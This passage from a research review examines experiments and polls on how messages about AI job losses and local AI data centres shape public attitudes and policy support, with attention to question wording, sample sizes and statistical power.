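A bleak message could also discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) describes experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States in which people read that AI would either replace human labour or create new jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with AI, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences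 attitudes towards democracy*.

This seems to contradict the speech experiment, where the pessimistic speech left people more willing to sign than the optimistic one. The promise of action may explain the difference. Battiston's politician describes a threat to jobs and then promises to protect workers, whereas the university's account of the other scenarios mentions no remedy. Roniger's articles about catastrophe also fit this explanation, because the hopeful one raised support for a regulator at least as much as the frightening one. An experiment could test this by giving people the pessimistic speech with and without its promise.

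### Worry about society and worry about oneself

At the end of the survey, people with jobs estimated how likely they were to lose them to AI or automation within five years. Their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. If anything, those who had read a speech were slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. The researchers had predicted little change, because earlier surveys suggested that people are more confident about their own jobs than about the economy.

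Political scientists distinguish sociotropic concern from egotropic concern, which is self-interested. A lorry driver who wants a robot tax to keep their own job has an egotropic reason, while a retired teacher who wants one because of what unemployment would do to the town has a sociotropic reason. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) argue in *Policy interventions for the future of work* that most research on attitudes to technology has looked at egotropic concern, although sociotropic concern could explain why people support policies they don't expect to need.

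People's concern about jobs across society can differ a lot from their concern about their own jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

Battiston and colleagues interpret their results as sociotropic, meaning driven by concern for society rather than for oneself. The pessimistic speech made people want more intervention without making them feel more at risk, so fear for their own jobs can't easily explain the change. This fits Haslberger and colleagues' finding that people who used ChatGPT wanted more government help without feeling more threatened.

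Respondents answered questions about AI's effect on jobs in general only before the speech, so the results don't show whether the speech made them more worried about society. They may have wanted intervention because they liked the politician's promise, or because the quiz had made them think about job losses.

The best evidence for the sociotropic interpretation is the reaction of people over 65, most of whom have no job to lose. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points and their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7. The researchers looked at about a dozen groups, so some differences would appear by chance, but the 7.7-point effect is four times its standard error. Messages about jobs also did well with this age group in the MaxDiff survey. Older people may be thinking of their children and grandchildren, which is neither self-interest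 nor quite concern for society.

Worry about other people's jobs does not always lead to support for policy. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) gave 2,977 Americans a news article about a food company that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some read that machines would replace the workers, and others read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs. In this experiment, which Golin and Rauh cite, general worry rose but views on policy did not change.

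The choice of control group may explain why Ladreit found no effect on policy views while Battiston and colleagues found one. Ladreit's control group also read about people losing their jobs, and close to 75% of them already supported retraining and financial help for such workers, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding automation to a story about layoffs. Participants in Ladreit's study also did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and they were more likely to call the layoffs justified when machines were the reason. A speech that blames "tech tycoons" gives people someone to be angry with, which Ladreit's article did not.

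To separate the two kinds of concern, researchers would have to vary whose jobs a message is about. Heinrich and Witko came close by telling people how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work. They expected both messages to raise support for regulating AI, especially among people who did the type of work described. On average, people responded only modestly. Anelli and co-authors' videos made the threat personal, but the study did not compare them with a speech about the whole economy.

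### Two months later

In December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the original respondents. By then, people who had read different speeches no longer differed significantly from each other or from the control group in their demand for intervention or their support for any of the policies.

Only about a quarter of the sample took part in the follow-up, which limits its ability to detect a lasting effect. If people from each arm were equally likely to return, about 690 had read the pessimistic speech and 870 had read nothing. A comparison of those two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 6.8 points. It would detect the original 6.7-point effect about four times in five if none of it had faded, but only about three times in ten if half remained. The test gave a p-value of 0.80, so the differences in the sample were probably small. The original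 effect probably did not last in full, but a few points of it could have.

During those two months, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed. These events affected every arm, so they can't have biased the comparison by themselves. But they may have changed what people had in mind when they said whether "policy-makers" should intervene, and given them stronger reasons for an opinion than a paragraph they had read in October.

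The effect may also have disappeared because the control group's views moved toward those of people who read the speech. About 40% of respondents had read at least one article or post about AI or automation since the first survey, and a quarter had looked up a political leader's position on it. If people in the control group read the same warnings in the news, the two groups would end up giving similar answers even though the speech's readers had not changed their minds back. To tell whether this happened or the speech's effect faded, researchers need to know how each group's answers changed between the two surveys.

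The follow-up also tests a single reading of one speech, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months and voters already like or dislike the speaker. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that candidates of either party should campaign against AI's harms. A better test of such a campaign would name the candidate, send some people the speech once and others every week, and put the petition link directly below the speech.

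## Local consequences: a data centre in the respondent's area

The speeches about AI and jobs described effects on a whole economy, but a data centre (a building full of computers that can train and run AI models) affects one place. It may bring its neighbours noise, higher electricity bills and a strained water supply, or jobs and tax revenue. Researchers have studied data centres more than any other local consequence of AI, and campaigners such as those advised by Engagious already mention them early in their scripts.

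By mid-2026 most Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, but this is weak evidence that local messages make people worry about AI. Most of the evidence comes from polls about a local project. Some studies also vary the project's description, such as its energy source. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the location by telling some people that a harm from AI will happen in their area and others that it will happen elsewhere in the country.

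### Opposition rose while worry about AI did not

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area in February and March 2026, and 61% did in June and July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively in the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds.

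The summer survey's margin of error was 3.5 points. If the spring survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. The true change in negative expectations was probably between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 2. A ceiling effect can't explain the lack of a clear rise, because 61% of respondents did not expect a negative impact and could still have changed their minds.

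Americans' opposition to a local data centre varied little with how much they used AI, although their expectations of AI's effect on the country varied a lot. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country and 64% opposed a local data centre. Among frequent users, the figures were 29% and 60%.

### Why people can oppose the building without fearing AI

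Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre in March 2026. When Gallup asked for reasons in April, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, including traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining opposition.

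Moving the data centre a hundred miles away would answer most of these objections. It would not help someone who fears that AI will escape human control, because a model trained in the next state would be just as dangerous. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 69 US jurisdictions had enacted moratoriums on building data centres. It also quotes an energy executive, Wannie Park, who says that developers turned away from one place will go to another. A moratorium may therefore protect the neighbours without reducing the total amount of computing.

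Opposition to a data centre and fear of AI can occur in any combination:

| | Fears dangerous AI | Does not fear dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposes a local data centre** | Wants to slow AI down and will start with this building | Uses a chatbot every day but dreads the noise |
| **Accepts a local data centre** | Thinks the company will build it somewhere anyway and wants safety tests instead | Expects jobs and lower property taxes |

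The two people in the top row would give the same answer in a poll about the data centre, but a campaign for AI safety tests would probably appeal much more to the first.

Many opponents also say they would change their minds for money. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 65% opposed a local data centre and about 17% supported one. The researchers asked all the non-supporters how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The institute calculates that paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million. Because half of the non-supporters want more than that amount per person, support would rise to just under 60%.

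These prices are hypothetical, and people might ask for more in a real negotiation. But $10,000 makes much more sense as compensation for noise and higher bills than for a risk of human extinction. Someone who fears extinction might still take the money if they expect the company to build elsewhere, so the local question is a poor measure of that fear.

### How far the question and the date matter

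In November 2025, a Harvard/MIT poll found 32% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Gallup found 71% opposed only four months later. Opinion turned against data centres during that period, but the polls' questions also differed.

In December 2025, researchers at the California Institute of Technology told registered voters how much water and electricity a "hyperscale" (very large) data centre had used, then asked them about such a facility. More than 60% were opposed (Clark and Halsey, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*). The same month, the polling firm Change Research found that 52% of registered voters opposed data centres in their local area (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026).

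The last column below leaves out people who did not take a side.

| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opponents among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Caltech | December 2025 | Over 60% | About 15% or less | About 80% or more |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
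| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |

Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people about local data centres at about the same time and got results 22 points apart. Most of the gap probably arose because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. About 30% of Annenberg's respondents did not take a side, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll did. Among people who took a side, the two polls nearly agree.

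The Harvard and Caltech results differ by about 30 points, even though both surveys used YouGov, ran one month apart, and had roughly a quarter of respondents who did not take a side. Harvard's respondents also judged a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse, and a data centre may look harmless next to a petrochemical plant. They also answered questions about jobs and economic growth, while Caltech's respondents read only about water and electricity. Harvard surveyed adults in general and Caltech surveyed registered voters, but this seems unlikely to account for so large a gap.

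Another November poll, by Ipsos for the property company Redfin, asked 4,000 adults about AI data centres in their neighbourhood. WRE News' *Nearly Half of Americans Take NIMBY Approach to Data Centers* (2026) reports that 47% did not want one, 15 points more than in Harvard's poll. Unlike Harvard's question, this one mentioned AI and asked about a smaller area, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

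Caltech's next survey is a further reason to suspect the wording. In March 2026, 32% of its respondents supported a proposed data centre in their county (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*). That is at least twice the support Caltech found in December, yet support was falling in polls that repeated the same question. In Change Research's polls, local support fell from 36% in December to about 25% in April.

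Polls are much more consistent on the change in opposition over time than on its level. Marshall (2026), in *Don't Panic over Data Centers*, cites Politico polls in which opposition to a nearby data centre rose from 28% in January to 41% in July. Annenberg's July figure was 20 points higher than Politico's, but both found a rise of 12 or 13 points. Comparing Politico's January figure with Annenberg's July figure would give a rise of 33 points, mostly because the questions differed.

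### The building or the AI industry?

Researchers at Harvard and the University of Virginia disagree about what people are judging when they oppose a data centre.

Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard poll, thinks people judge data centres as they judge other large facilities. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) scores support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants at 0.37 but below car factories at 0.57 and warehouses at 0.61. About two thirds of respondents expected higher electricity prices, and nearly as many expected long-term jobs.

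People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. After adjusting for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, Ansolabehere estimated that the relationship was about half as strong. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But asking "Will this make your community a better place to live?" is close to asking "Do you support this?", so this result is less informative than it sounds. Someone who already dislikes the project will probably answer no to both.

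The Virginia researchers ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge "the AI industry at large" when they consider a data centre. This overview gives no percentages. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that people opposed data centres even more than nuclear plants, and attributes this to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (quoted in Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

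The experiment randomly assigned the type of facility, so it can show that people oppose data centres more than warehouses. It didn't vary how much people trusted the owner, so it can't show that distrust is the reason. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use may come to distrust the company that wants to build it. Cole also reports that people expect fewer local jobs and benefits from data centres than from warehouses, which is the kind of local judgement that Ansolabehere describes.

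A poll by Public First for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centres, comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 24% opposed building more data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 33% opposed building more to train AI models. Support was 42% for the everyday services and 31% for AI training. Mentioning AI training therefore seems to lower support and raise opposition by about 10 points each, although the questions were about the whole country and ITIF does not mention random assignment.

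Change Research found a smaller difference. One version of its April 2026 question said that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other left AI out. National opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and the local results barely differed. If the firm split its 2,702 voters evenly and at random, a 4-point difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Leaving out AI doesn't make people forget that data centres are used for it. ITIF's gap may be larger because saying that a building is for banking gives people a different use to think about.

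The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask. In Virginia's June survey, nearly 80% said that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them. When asked an open question, opponents mostly wrote about water, resources and the environment. Both answers can be honest, since people may care about something without thinking of it first.

If opposition to data centres were mainly about AI, people who like AI should be much less opposed to them. They were in Caltech's December survey, where moderate and heavy users of AI were also about 20% less likely to oppose a data centre. By July, Annenberg found almost no difference. The gap between age groups changed even more. In the Redfin poll, 48% of Generation Z supported a neighbourhood AI data centre, compared with 22% of baby boomers, but in Annenberg's survey under-30s were the most opposed age group, at 70%.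 These polls asked different questions, but they suggest that many young people who are comfortable with AI have turned against data centres.

Harvard's conclusion may also have been more accurate in November 2025 than it is now. Data centres then scored between petrochemical plants and car factories. In ITIF's August 2026 poll, they ranked last of ten kinds of local development, with 20 points more opposition than support, while warehouses had 21 points more support than opposition. Harvard did not report asking about trust in AI companies, so it could have missed the influence of that trust even in November.

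People probably object to data centres mainly for local reasons, with their attitudes to AI and its companies adding to the objection. Virginia's stronger claim, that people are judging the industry as a whole, goes beyond the evidence. Even if it is right, distrusting an industry is different from fearing what its technology might do. Someone can think AI companies will get a tax break at everyone else's expense without expecting AI to harm anyone.

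### What happens when researchers change the description

Data centre operators say that people overestimate the importance of water use, and some commentators think the public lacks context for the figures. Caltech's December survey tested whether context changes opinions. All 2,247 voters read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water for training an AI model in July 2022, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

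| Version | Added comparison |
|---|---|
| Figures only | None |
| Water | 17 Olympic swimming pools, or a month's water for 7 golf courses |
| Electricity | A month's electricity for 100,000 homes, or for a new aluminium smelter |

Opposition was above 60% in each group, and the comparisons made little difference.

With about 750 people per group, and allowing for the survey's weighting, the experiment could reliably detect differences of at least about 8 points, so a smaller effect could easily exist. The comparisons may also have had opposite effects, because 17 swimming pools sounds like a lot of water for one building, while 7 golf courses makes it sound ordinary. Testing each comparison separately would show whether they cancelled out.

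All respondents read the figures, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the figures had. They may have had a large effect, since Clark and Halsey's result was at least 8 points higher than what Change Research found the same month among registered voters who weren't shown that text.

Support for a local data centre shifts more when the project itself changes. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck for the climate coalition America Is All In, reports 53% support for a nearby AI data centre powered mainly by clean energy and 31% for one powered by fossil fuels. In Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the same coalition, opponents of a local data centre outnumbered supporters by 9 points, but supporters led by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil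 fuels.

Rules about AI had a similar effect in the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). The share of likely voters who would keep a data centre out of their community was 57% with no AI-specific rules and 38% with safety guardrails.

None of these three polls reports random assignment. If the same people answered both versions, they could see what the pollsters were comparing, which tends to exaggerate differences. Accepting a data centre with guardrails also doesn't show that someone opposed it out of fear of AI. They may see the guardrails as compensation for a building they dislike.

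In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) ran a German conjoint experiment, in which people evaluated hypothetical data centre projects. The researchers varied the projects' features at random to estimate the effect of each one. The nationality of the company running the data centre mattered most, with people strongly preferring German or European firms to American or Chinese ones. Electricity prices and water use also mattered a lot. In a separate experiment, reminding people about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own digital infrastructure, only slightly raised support for building more data centres. Information about who owns a project therefore seems to matter more than a reminder of why ownership is important.

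The Virginia researchers also tested four conditions to find out which kinds of local investment people want from developers. They asked people for their opinions, randomly assigned them to a condition, then asked again. With about 500 people per condition, a comparison between two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points on an evenly split yes/no question. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the detectable difference by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, reducing it to about 5 points. The institute's overview describes the design but gives no effect sizes.

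Large swings in other polls often come from asking people whether an argument moved them. The Rainey Center read voters eight arguments for data centres and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. The highest-scoring argument, at a net 37%, was that people had spread lies about data centres and that the centres bring their own power and recycle water. As in Wilson's reading experiment, such self-reports probably exaggerate the change, so the result doesn't show that this argument works where Caltech's comparisons failed.

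### Messages about AI's effect on the environment

Environmental messages can also change what people think of AI more generally. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by more alongside other measures. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. A control group read nothing. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a news article for others, which made almost no difference.

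All answers were on a scale from −100 to +100. The table shows differences from the control group, and an asterisk marks effects that were significant at the 5% level in the researchers' tests.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |
| AI will be good for my own life | +3.3 | −5.7* |
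| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4* |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
| I will use chatbots more in the next six months | −0.6 | −9.3* |

The negative text changed views about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The regulation result is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a rise and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. An ordinary two-sided test would give 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 11 points. The regulation question was about environmental rules, so the result provides no evidence on support for AI safety laws.

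The positive text had its largest policy effect on subsidies for heating and cooling, almost exactly its topic. The negative text discussed AI in general, including ChatGPT, and had broader effects. This may be why it changed views about humanity when the positive text did not, and the researchers suggest a similar explanation. The evidence for an effect on views about people's own lives is weaker, because that effect was not statistically significant without adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

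Two differences may explain why optimism about humanity fell by 10.5 points in Brodeur's experiment, while Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose without more pessimism about AI. Brodeur's participants had just read that AI could be a serious obstacle to fighting climate change. People following a dispute about a nearby data centre may hear only about wells and electricity bills, which give them less reason to change their minds about AI. Brodeur's experiment also measured opinions straight after reading, while Annenberg compared surveys months apart.

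Neither text mentioned the reader's area, so the results don't show whether local environmental harm is more persuasive than global harm. The Blue Rose deck includes messages about local costs, and they did not do especially well:

| Message | Change in support |
|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions | +1.9 points |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 points |
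| Protect children using AI | +1.3 points |
| Stand up to Trump and technology billionaires over data centres | +0.6 points |
| Oppose data centres that shift costs onto local communities | +0.6 points |

These appear to be randomised tests of messages for Democratic candidates for governor, with support for the candidate as the outcome, but the deck doesn't describe the control group or give a sample size. A simple yes/no comparison would need about 23,000 people per arm to detect the 1.3-point gap between the best message and the one about local costs. The data centre messages also attacked Trump or large companies, and the deck groups them with abstract appeals about fairness and corruption. A plainer message about one town's water bills might do better.

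### The respondent's area against the country

The closest thing to a test of location comes from polls that ask about the same kind of building at several distances. Change Research has done this three times. The figures show the share of voters opposed:

| Date | Anywhere in the United States | In the local area | Near the respondent's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| December 2025 | 42% | 52% | 64% |
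| April 2026 | 53% | 65% | 73–74% |

Opposition is higher when the data centre is closer, but the gap between national and local opposition stayed at 10 to 12 points while both rose by 39 points. Global Strategy Group also found a 10-point gap, with 34% opposed to data centres nationally and 44% opposed to them in their own community. Nearness therefore seems to add a fairly steady amount to opposition, and does little to explain why opposition grew so fast. Annenberg described the change it found as concentrated on data centres near people's homes, but Change Research's figures suggest that people turned against data centres everywhere, and that Annenberg's local question measured part of that wider change.

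Neither Change Research nor Global Strategy Group describes randomly assigning respondents to questions about different locations. The same voters seem to have answered every version, and someone who has just accepted data centres nationally may use the local question to make an exception. As with the dates in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, location may affect answers less when people see only one version.

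Location also changes what people get from a data centre. If it is in another state, they can still use the AI without living next to the cooling fans, so it makes sense to support data centres nationally and oppose one nearby. Most harms from AI don't come with a benefit like this. For example, nobody benefits when an AI system makes a dangerous mistake at a distant hospital. The 10-point gap may therefore be a poor guide to how much more people would worry if the mistake happened at their own hospital.

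Caltech's March survey covered national, state and county bans, but it can't measure the effect of location either. The researchers asked about a state ban only if people hadn't supported a national one, and about a county ban only if they had supported neither, so total support could not fall, whatever people thought of local control. Support for a national ban was 35%. Including people who then supported a state ban brought the total to 46%, and including those who then supported a county ban brought it to 52%.

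Heering and Voeten asked about data centres in Germany in general in their experiment on digital sovereignty, and about data centres in people's own communities in their conjoint experiment (Heering, 2025). The experiments differed in too many other ways to show the effect of location.

A real test would randomly name either the respondent's own county or a distant one and keep the rest of the text the same. Nobel and Hiscox's wildfire emails, half of which named the homeowner's suburb, show that this is practical. The test would need about 400 people per arm to detect a 10-point difference in opposition to a data centre, and about 4,400 per arm to detect a 3-point difference in support for an AI safety law. It should also include a harm that doesn't involve a building, such as an AI system wrongly cutting off a county's electricity, because people might object to a data centre simply as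 something unpleasant to live near.

Living near a data centre seems to affect people's views less than a local dispute about one. Bove (2026) reports a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which opposition had spread well beyond the towns with new construction. Global Strategy Group found that people in counties with existing data centres had views much like everyone else's, while rural voters in counties with a contested project were more hostile. The disputes may have caused this hostility or resulted from it.

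Opponents also feel more strongly than supporters. In Gallup's poll, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favour. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that only a minority said they would do nothing if a company proposed a data centre nearby. However, the petitions in the speech experiment showed that far more people promise to act than do. Local politics may affect whether opposition leads to bans. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 counties in Michigan had banned data centres, compared with one in Texas.
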